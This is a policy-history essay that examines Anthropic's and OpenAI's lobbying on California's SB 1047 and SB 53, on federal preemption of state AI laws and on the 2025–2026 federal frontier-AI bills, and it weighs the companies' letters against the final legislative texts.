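Amodei's letter to the governor nevertheless went further in favour of the bill than Anthropic had promised. In July the company had committed to support the bill only if it got every change it requested, and it got perhaps half. Amodei could easily have cited the rejected requests as a reason to oppose the bill, but he told the governor, before the Assembly had voted, that it was probably worth having. This suggests that the July conditions were not a pretext for opposing any version of the bill.

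### From testing and auditing to deterrence

In July 2024, Anthropic asked California not to enforce testing standards before harm occurred. A year earlier, Amodei had asked the US Senate for a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models. Anthropic's July letter cited his testimony about the danger but didn't mention his recommendation of mandatory tests. Anthropic made no request in the letter about the bill's audits.

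One request concerned federal policy in outline, and the other concerned a detailed state bill. Anthropic's main argument in July, that safety methods were still immature, also matched Amodei's earlier point about measurement. But that was a reason to go slowly on testing, and Anthropic went further by proposing a law under which a company could write a poor plan and face no penalty until a disaster happened. Its position on what the state should enforce before harm occurred had become weaker.

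In an August letter, Amodei wrote that a prescriptive framework, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". He also estimated that serious misuse of AI could become possible in one to three years, so the danger might arrive before the framework. In the meantime he preferred adaptable rules, such as outside audits or liability, and he also mentioned regulating insurance, which could help with losses larger than a company could pay. This does not address the objection that a state will be late if it waits for best practices before it starts building expertise.

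The forecast counts in Amodei's favour when judging his later changes of position. He called for binding federal rules in 2026, at the early end of his range, and had stated the condition publicly two years earlier. The forecast fits less well with his 2026 claim that legislation in 2023 and 2024 could easily have missed the real risks. In August 2024 he thought one such bill, despite its faults, was likely to do more good than harm.

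### OpenAI's opposition and the replies

Jason Kwon's letter for OpenAI and Amodei's letter are both dated 21 August, after the amendments. Kwon argued for federal control and wrote that states hiring their own specialists would compete with federal agencies for scarce talent. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state.

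Amodei considered the same federal argument but reached a different conclusion. He agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but wrote that Congress was unlikely to act in time. He suggested that California could draw on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, which would address part of Kwon's concern about expertise.

Wiener answered OpenAI the same day. He pointed out that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, and said that he too would prefer a federal law but doubted that Congress would pass one. He added that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California, since it applied to developers doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters.

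Wiener was largely right about the letter. Kwon mentioned the safety plans, the Attorney General's role and the board that would oversee the state's work, but only to object that a state was involved. He did not argue that any of them was badly designed, and he proposed no amendments. His objection would apply to any state law on these dangers, however well drafted, so Wiener could not meet OpenAI's concerns by changing the bill, as he had partly done with Anthropic's. Kwon's economic warning has slightly more merit than Wiener allowed, because a company could still refuse to sell its models in California, though few would want to give up so large a market.

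Former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders also responded in a public letter. They had left the company because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, and they said its opposition to the bill disappointed but did not surprise them. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual regulation. This was slightly unfair, because he had asked for a federal licensing agency. They had a better response to the argument that regulation should be federal, which was that Congress could always override California with its own law, so nobody needed to block the state bill to leave room for a federal one. The bill's final text supported this point by stating that the act would not apply where federal law preempted it.

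On 26 August Elon Musk wrote on X that it was a tough call, but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had argued for regulating AI for more than 20 years. He was hesitant too, but unlike Amodei he said what the state should do. The bill would have covered xAI once its models passed the threshold, so supporting it could have worked against his own interests. But he was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed opposing the company. His post was not a formal submission from xAI, and it did not explain which provisions he liked.

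### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its AI in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would impose strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems were developing.

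Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's or Anthropic's main argument. He rejected the view, close to Kwon's, that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. This fits poorly with Anthropic's deterrence model, under which the state would do little about a poor plan until a catastrophe occurred. Anthropic had accepted the $100 million threshold in July and wanted the state to be able to narrow the law further, whereas Newsom thought the bill might already miss dangerous models.

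Newsom's veto message contains no evidence that either company's letter was decisive, though it may not give his real reasons. He had also heard opposition to the bill from technology companies, investors and prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi.

### Did Anthropic gut the bill or save it?

Critics accuse Anthropic of gutting SB 1047, or of trying to kill it, while claiming to care about safety. Anthropic withheld support late in the legislative process, and Wiener then dropped the Frontier Model Division, penalties in cases where no harm had occurred, and the stricter legal standard. Anthropic still did not endorse the bill. Its defenders reply that the bill could not have become law as written, and that Anthropic's changes gave it a chance.

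The documents support part of the accusation. Anthropic asked for a much weaker bill, and the final text matches many of its requests. TechRepublic credited the company in its headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Calvin credited a wider range of groups, describing talks with industry, academic and open-source groups, and he attributed the end of uniform pricing to both startups and larger companies. Some of the August changes can't have originated with Anthropic's letter, because the Assembly committee recorded in June that Wiener had already promised to develop the board's structure and to move a planned public computing cluster into the state's university system.

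The bill had also been getting softer for months when Anthropic pushed hard in the same direction. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March version barred some developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. In June, the Assembly committee proposed removing that rule, and at the start of July the requirement for an auditor's certificate before release was dropped.

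Losing early penalties seriously weakened SB 1047, but "gutted" is too strong. Developers would still have had to publish safety plans, undergo audits and hold back dangerous models, and the Attorney General could still have gone to court before anyone was hurt. The final bill kept as much as it did partly because Wiener refused some of Anthropic's requests.

The defenders' claim is also hard to prove. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, so it isn't clear that the original bill would have failed in the legislature. Its greatest obstacle was the governor, and he vetoed the amended text anyway. The amendments may have won votes in the Assembly or kept the governor's decision close, but nobody can know how the July bill would have fared.

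The public documents contain little evidence about Anthropic's private conduct or whether it wanted the bill to fail. According to some accounts, the company worked behind the scenes to weaken or stop the bill, going beyond what it asked for in writing, but these accounts rely on anonymous sources. They could be true, but an outsider can't check them or tell whether a source saw opposition to the whole bill or hard bargaining over the same amendments. Amodei's letter is evidence against the claim that Anthropic was trying to kill the bill, because joining OpenAI's opposition would have been an easier way to do that.

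The letters fit more than one explanation. Commercial interest would explain Anthropic's resistance to early penalties and strong whistleblower rules, both of which would have applied to its own future models. Cloud providers would have had to carry out the customer checks, and two of the largest, Amazon and Google, were major investors in Anthropic. But Anthropic also offered to share liability for catastrophes that other people caused with its models, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to protect revenue. The offer was a smaller concession than it might seem, since Anthropic described it as mostly strengthening and clarifying existing law.

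There is also some evidence of strategic adaptation. Anthropic told Wicks that a narrower bill could attract more support, and Amodei complained to Newsom that the sponsors had been slow to see how much opposition unnecessary burdens would create. Wiener's next bill, SB 53 in 2025, was much closer to what Anthropic had said it wanted, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the company's support.

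## Federal preemption of state AI laws

By the spring of 2025, legislators in nearly every state had introduced AI bills. AI companies could fight each bill separately or ask Congress to override them all at once. OpenAI asked for an override in March. Anthropic opposed the override that the House passed in May, and said it would accept limits on state regulation only in exchange for a federal rule.

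### How preemption works

The supremacy clause in Article VI of the Constitution lets federal law override state law, but Congress has to legislate first. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who favours preemption, explained in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) that Congress would also have to decide which state laws to override. It could override every state law on AI, or only those on how developers train and test the most powerful models, which would leave states free to regulate uses such as hiring.

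Congress must also decide whether federal law should be a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than it does, or a floor, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. A company that objects to a patchwork of state laws will usually want a ceiling, because a floor would still let each of the fifty states pass its own stricter rules.

Preemption laws normally replace state rules with a federal one. Congress did this for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, and has never really overridden the states without replacing their rules, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that Congress seldom preempts without a replacement. Preemption laws tend to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than it fears any single federal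 rule.

Suppose a state requires developers to publish their safety plans. If Congress replaces that law with a national requirement, developers write one plan and the public can still read it, but if Congress only cancels the state law, nobody has to publish anything. The companies also lose much of their reason to accept a federal rule later, since the threat of state laws made them willing to compromise.

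### OpenAI's proposal of March 2025

Early in 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied on 13 March with a submission signed by Chris Lehane. Its detailed proposals begin with a chapter on preemption (Lehane, 2025).

Under the proposal, a developer could work with a federal office in the Department of Commerce, perhaps a remodelled AI Safety Institute, on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The office would learn about the developer's models and their risks, and could test the models on secure government premises. In return, the developer would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information it shared. It would also get "liability protections including preemption" from state regulations on frontier model security. The only such regulation Lehane named was SB 1047,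 which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Lehane said that avoiding "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive to take part (Insurance Journal, 2025).

It is unclear how many state laws OpenAI wanted to override. OpenAI opens the chapter by proposing relief for companies from the 781 AI bills already introduced that year, many of which had nothing to do with frontier model security. But its specific request covers only laws on frontier model security. Only this narrower reading is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 letter on SB 1047, in which Jason Kwon accepted state rules on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

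On either reading, the proposal did not require participating companies to meet any standard. The federal office would help develop technical standards, but Lehane did not say that companies had to follow them to keep their exemption, or what would happen if a model did badly in a test. A developer could apparently hand over a dangerous model for testing, release it anyway and remain exempt from state safety law. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane wrote that people who build with OpenAI's tools should follow common-sense technical standards and be held accountable when they don't, but he proposed no equivalent duty for the companies that make the models.

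Kwon had argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks because its agencies had the expertise. By March 2025, there was less federal regulation to defer to. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order, which Kwon had praised. The order had required developers to tell the government when they trained models above a certain size (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). Congress had also failed to pass the bill to write the AI Safety Institute into law. A company that wanted federal regulation to come first had good reason to ask for some, but OpenAI asked for relief from state law in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

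The proposal puzzled even some critics of state regulation. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, had warned in 2024 about a patchwork of state AI laws, according to a Lawfare article. He told Nguyen (2025), in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, that OpenAI's idea of preemption "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen added that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the state laws. This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI had described an office and a programme, though neither would have imposed obligations on developers.

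In an August interview that Obsolete quotes, Wiener had said that the companies telling states to leave an issue to Congress were often the ones making it impossible for Congress to act. He cited net neutrality, where telecom and cable companies killed a federal effort before California passed its own law in 2018. OpenAI had not blocked a federal AI safety law, so his criticism applies to it only loosely. But its 2025 proposal would have removed state rules without creating a federal one, which is the outcome he had described.

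Lehane's main argument was about China. He wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that the January release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 five months before R1 came out, so its opposition to state AI rules did not begin with that new evidence. A binding federal law would be just as hard to enforce against Chinese companies, so the enforcement argument also counts against replacing state rules with binding federal ones.

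OpenAI's opposition to state AI regulation had broadened since 2024, when Kwon opposed one bill. Lehane asked Congress to exempt participating companies from all state AI laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a much broader measure to the One Big Beautiful Bill, a budget bill containing many of Trump's priorities. According to Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, the measure would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any regulation aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would not have created any federal rules, even voluntary ones. The House passed the whole bill by one vote.

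In the Senate, budget bills need only a simple majority, but each provision has to concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore attached the moratorium to $500 million of new money for rural broadband. A state that took any of this money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws or risk losing its share of a $42.5 billion programme. Obsolete pointed out that this put the most pressure on states with small budgets, which were less likely to regulate AI. Montana and New York were due similar sums from the larger programme, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's.

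David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the moratorium the "correct small government position", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. He also said the federal government should have its own moderate regulatory regime, but the moratorium did not provide one.

Supporters often said that state laws conflicted with one another. Laws can vary without conflicting, and a company can usually comply with varying laws by following the strictest. When Obsolete's reporter asked for AI laws that no company could obey at the same time, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that backed the moratorium, replied that state legislation used 57 definitions of AI. Differing definitions make compliance harder, but they do not make it impossible to obey every law.

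Forty state attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably have blocked, including laws against explicit deepfakes. To win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, backers shortened the pause to five years and tried to exempt laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses. The exemptions applied only if a law placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that would have given companies much to dispute in court.

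On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin probably exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Cruz soon promised to bring the proposal back (Center for American Progress, 2025) and included it in a legislative framework that September.

### What the companies did

Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in a New York Times article on 5 June. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that after ten "all bets are off" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy as a backstop.

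Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to write a transparency standard for AI companies. Until they did, he thought states should be free to pass narrow laws. Anthropic repeated this position in July in its response to the finished AI Action Plan. It shared the administration's worry about a burdensome patchwork of state laws and said transparency rules would ideally come from a single national standard. But it said it would continue to oppose blocking state laws on powerful AI "if the federal government fails to act".

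Anthropic's position on preemption seems not to have changed since 2024, when Amodei told Newsom that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator but was unlikely to act in time. The company's March 2025 submission to the White House did not mention preemption, so the article was its first prominent statement on the subject.

Anthropic's private lobbying seems to have matched what it said in public. On 30 May, six days before the article, Albergotti cited two unnamed people in reporting that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against the measure. Anthropic declined to comment. The account is more credible because its sources, who described officials as angry with Anthropic, were not admirers of the company.

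OpenAI was less direct. Lehane posted in support of preemption on LinkedIn while the Senate was considering the bill. When asked about preemption at a live recording of the podcast *Hard Fork*, Sam Altman said that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess". He still wanted some regulation, preferably adaptable and aimed at risky capabilities, but doubted that a rulemaking process lasting several years could keep up with the technology. Neither comment amounts to endorsing a ten-year ban with no federal replacement, which went further than OpenAI had asked in March, though Lehane's post helped the only preemption measure then before the Senate.

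There is little evidence of what OpenAI did in private. A political consultant who advised opponents of the moratorium told Obsolete that OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had lobbied fairly tamely against state safety laws compared with Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium, and Obsolete's summary of that report doesn't mention OpenAI. Another lobbyist said that large technology companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it openly would look greedy. This lobbyist was anonymous and opposed the moratorium, but if the claim is true, a company's public silence is poor evidence that it was neutral.

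OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to TechNet, a trade association that had told the White House in March that Congress should consider a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards existed. Amodei objected to blocking state laws before a federal rule was in place, and the company made its disagreement public in a national newspaper. Anthropic's membership fees still helped pay for TechNet's advocacy.

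Anthropic wanted federal agencies to adopt more AI, but its stance antagonised the government, a potential customer. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) traced the dispute partly to state laws and the moratorium. Albergotti saw possible benefits for Anthropic, such as recruiting researchers who admired its principles and being better placed under the next president. Anthropic's opposition is harder to explain by short-term commercial interest, because those benefits were distant and uncertain while the White House was already angry.

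### Did Anthropic want to burden its rivals?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, gave a different commercial explanation. It argued that when the head of an established company calls for regulation, readers should suspect him of wanting to keep competitors out. It said that if Amodei got his way, Anthropic would face less competition and consumers would be worse off.

One reply is that the rules under discussion exempt small developers. In its July statement, Anthropic asked for public standards for "leading AI model developers", and its own transparency framework covered only the largest. Federal bills have taken the same approach. A House draft of June 2026 placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A start-up below that threshold would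 gain a small advantage over Anthropic, which would have to do the paperwork.

The exemption does not cover large rivals that have done less safety work and would have to spend more to comply. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so a transparency law would cost it relatively little. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks too, and publishing a safety plan doesn't keep anyone's product off the market, contrary to what Reason's headline suggested. The magazine would have a stronger case against mandatory testing, which Anthropic requested a year later.

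Two of the people Reason quoted raised a better objection to Amodei's policy. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, another libertarian organisation, supported a national transparency law but thought fifty state versions would be burdensome and might even make models harder to understand. Chilson said leading state proposals went well beyond transparency, to audits, liability and even criminal penalties. By opposing the moratorium, Amodei risked leaving companies with stricter state rules than he favoured. Anthropic would have to obey those rules too, which counts against Reason's explanation of his motive.

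### The executive order of December 2025

The administration tried again that autumn. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pressed lawmakers to put preemption into the annual defence bill (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry*, 2025). Congress did not enact preemption, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

The order required the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The order also gave several agencies until 11 March to take other steps towards preemption. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), only the Justice Department met the deadline, when it set up the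 task force in January.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption would require an act of Congress. Just before Trump signed the order, National Law Review pointed out that opponents could use the footnote against him.

The administration's pressure may still have had some effect in Colorado, which passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one that relies largely on notice requirements. Musk had supported SB 1047 two years earlier, but xAI's lawsuit is not a clear reversal because that bill concerned catastrophes and Colorado's law did not.

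In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on AI safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

### The federal bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework asking it to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework would shield developers from some lawsuits and would not create a new rulemaking agency. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework thin on details.

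On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, disclose their risk assessments before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day.

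Obernolte said in February 2025 that "We can't preempt something with nothing", but he supported the moratorium later that year. His new draft would replace the state laws with a substantial federal framework. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He noted that attitudes in Washington had shifted since Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking ability in April.

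House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, warning that companies would use it in court against other state laws. Meanwhile, the White House was working with Republicans in Congress on a separate package, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026).

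Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the preemption would also cover California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarking.

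In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum rather than a maximum, so that it would preempt only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal rule in their place |
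|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | Laws on frontier model security, for companies that take part | None; voluntary cooperation and testing |
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Laws aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years unless renewed | Published safety plans, audits twice a year and fines |
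| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Published risk plans, incident reports and independent review |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less strict than the federal one | As above, with wider incident reporting and disclosures about AI that helps to build AI |

### The companies' terms in 2026

On 10 June 2026, six days after the House draft appeared, Anthropic repeated that Congress should not block state AI laws unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks" (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). Anthropic also wanted Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. According to The American Bazaar (2026), the proposal was part of what Anthropic called its Advanced AI Framework.

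Anthropic still wanted a federal rule before any limit on the states, but it now wanted a stronger rule than the transparency standard it had sought in 2025. The House draft already went beyond transparency, although its auditors would check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, even if that plan was poor. A sceptic might say that Anthropic increased its demands just as Congress was ready to meet the earlier ones. Anthropic's defenders can point to Amodei's 2024 forecast about stricter rules, and he had never promised to settle for transparency permanently.

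OpenAI's terms changed more. Its 2025 proposal had been voluntary, but the blueprint for governing frontier AI that it published in 2026 included obligations for developers. The Institute for Security and Technology called the blueprint one of the first comprehensive frameworks from any frontier developer, but found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than how models would be measured, what the thresholds would be, or which institutions would assess them.

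That imbalance could exist simply because lawyers know how to write a preemption clause, while nobody has fully worked out how to measure dangerous capabilities. It could still do harm, because Congress can block state laws in a day, and a federal testing system might take years to build. If preemption took effect first, the country would have a temporary version of the 2025 moratorium. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal rules were working.

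OpenAI has also been trying to influence the states directly. Gizmodo, drawing on a Politico report, described OpenAI as at the forefront of AI companies' efforts to shape state policy, under a strategy called "reverse federalism". OpenAI seems to be adapting to repeated failures in Congress. Its September 2026 request for mandatory national rules is harder to classify, since the company may have changed its mind about regulation or recognized that Congress would not grant preemption without getting something in return.

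Trahan's floor would give OpenAI little of the relief it sought in 2025, because a state law as strict as SB 1047 could survive. Anthropic's condition would matter less under a floor, since states could still add to a weak federal law. But a floor would leave in place the patchwork of state laws that both companies have criticised. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia and a privacy advocate, speaking at a Washington panel on 1 December, both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia planned to reintroduce his bill, which the White House had opposed.

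## State transparency laws and the stronger rules proposed after them

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic spent a year asking for laws requiring developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. California passed such a law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois passed their own. In June 2026 Anthropic said that disclosure was no longer enough.

### Anthropic's requests after the veto

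Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* came out in October 2024, a month after the veto, and urged governments to act within eighteen months. It proposed that developers be required to publish a policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describing which capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. They would also have to publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. Anthropic wanted "some mechanism" for checking that these statements were true but did not say who should check them.

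Anthropic also wanted the law to encourage good safety plans, because a company forced to publish its plan could publish a weak one. Regulators might list the dangers that every plan had to address, or set standards for the plans. Anthropic said it was unsure which method would work best. Its position was still stricter than the proposal in its July letter on SB 1047, which would have left the contents of a plan to the developer and relied on liability after a catastrophe.

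Anthropic's next request, in July 2025, was weaker. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and certify that they were following it. With each new model, they would also publish a system card summarising the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic no longer asked for outside checks or for any pressure on companies to write better plans, and it warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because testing methods go out of date within months. It called the proposal an interim step and said disclosure could help lawmakers decide whether to go further.

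Donald Trump returned to office between the two requests, and the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws six days before the second. Amodei later said that transparency had felt like all that was possible, which would make the weaker request strategic adaptation. At the time, however, Anthropic gave a technical reason, that the technology was changing quickly. It had said the same in October 2024, but had concluded then only that the rules should be flexible.

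### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on a report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's three lead authors, joined Anthropic as its global affairs chief fourteen months after it came out. His appointment came too late to show that Anthropic influenced the report.

The bill's strictest duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to *SB 53*, an 11 September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators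 were involved. They must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published, with the contents left to the developer | Published, with a duty of reasonable care | Published and followed, with no set standard |
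| Releasing a dangerous model | State acts only if catastrophe is imminent | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | No bar |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of false statements or ignored plans; no contractors | Broad protection, including contractors | Staff who work on the most serious risks, reporting dangers or violations; no contractors |
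| Audits | No request | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Penalties | For a missing or ignored plan, or false statements | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million |
| Liability | Quality of the plan counts after a catastrophe | Quality of the plan counts | Nothing new |

SB 53 met most of Anthropic's July 2024 requests. It let developers decide what their safety plans contain and created no new AI regulator, since incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It roughly kept SB 1047's requirement that companies adopt a safety plan of their own design and be honest about it, and dropped the rest of that bill. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei's August 2024 letter, in which he called that requirement "a major improvement, with very little downside."

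However, Anthropic's case for leaving safety plans alone had depended on the threat of liability. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, points out that SB 53 imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI. California therefore adopted the light supervision Anthropic had wanted without the deterrent meant to compensate for it.

The developer in the earlier example spends $200 million on computing power and publishes a safety plan with no serious test for attacks on a power grid. If its revenue is above $500 million, SB 53 applies to it in full, but the state can't penalise it for leaving out the test. After an attack, victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. If the developer had promised the test and then skipped it, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, compared with the $20 million that SB 1047 would have allowed after an attack.

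SB 53 did less well when measured against Anthropic's October 2024 post. It was fairly simple and required companies to publish plans and evaluations, but it included no independent check on what they published and little to make them improve a poor plan.

### The late amendments

In July, SB 53 proposed yearly independent audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Legislators weakened the bill on 5 September by removing the audits, raising the threshold to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, so the maximum penalty would equal about eight minutes of the company's revenue.

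Legislators also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential. They took away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers and instead had a state department make recommendations to the legislature. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in the July text to more than 50 in the September text.

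The committee wrote that the changes were meant to address "opposition concerns", but did not say who had asked for them. It listed Anthropic as a supporter of the bill. TechNet, a trade association whose members included Anthropic and OpenAI, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Removing contractors matches Anthropic's 2024 request, but the higher revenue threshold differs from its 2025 proposal, which suggested around $100 million.

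Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said lawmakers should later require more detail about tests and let regulators update the rules, although the Attorney General had just lost a similar power. It also worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. It did not mention the dropped audits or the smaller penalty, even though it had asked for some form of verification the previous October. Perhaps it did not want to criticise a compromise just before the legislature voted, but the endorsement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic was still pressing for outside checks in 2025.

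### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI tried to reduce what California would require. On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to let companies meet the state's rules through other safety commitments. One was the European Union's Code of Practice, which is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. PYMNTS reported that, under the proposal, companies that signed the code would be presumed to comply with California's rules. Lehane also wanted the state to recognise agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that had replaced the AI Safety Institute. In a post accompanying the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

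*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" aimed at bills such as SB 53. That is a little harsh, since a company that already meets an equivalent rule can reasonably object to doing the paperwork twice. OpenAI was also offering more than the voluntary cooperation it had proposed in March. But the two sets of rules differed in one important respect. Wiener's office noted that European law has companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 makes them publish theirs. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company might have satisfied California without publishing its safety plans.

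The final text included a narrower version of the idea, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict and address catastrophic risks. The European code would not qualify. When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonising state and federal rules.

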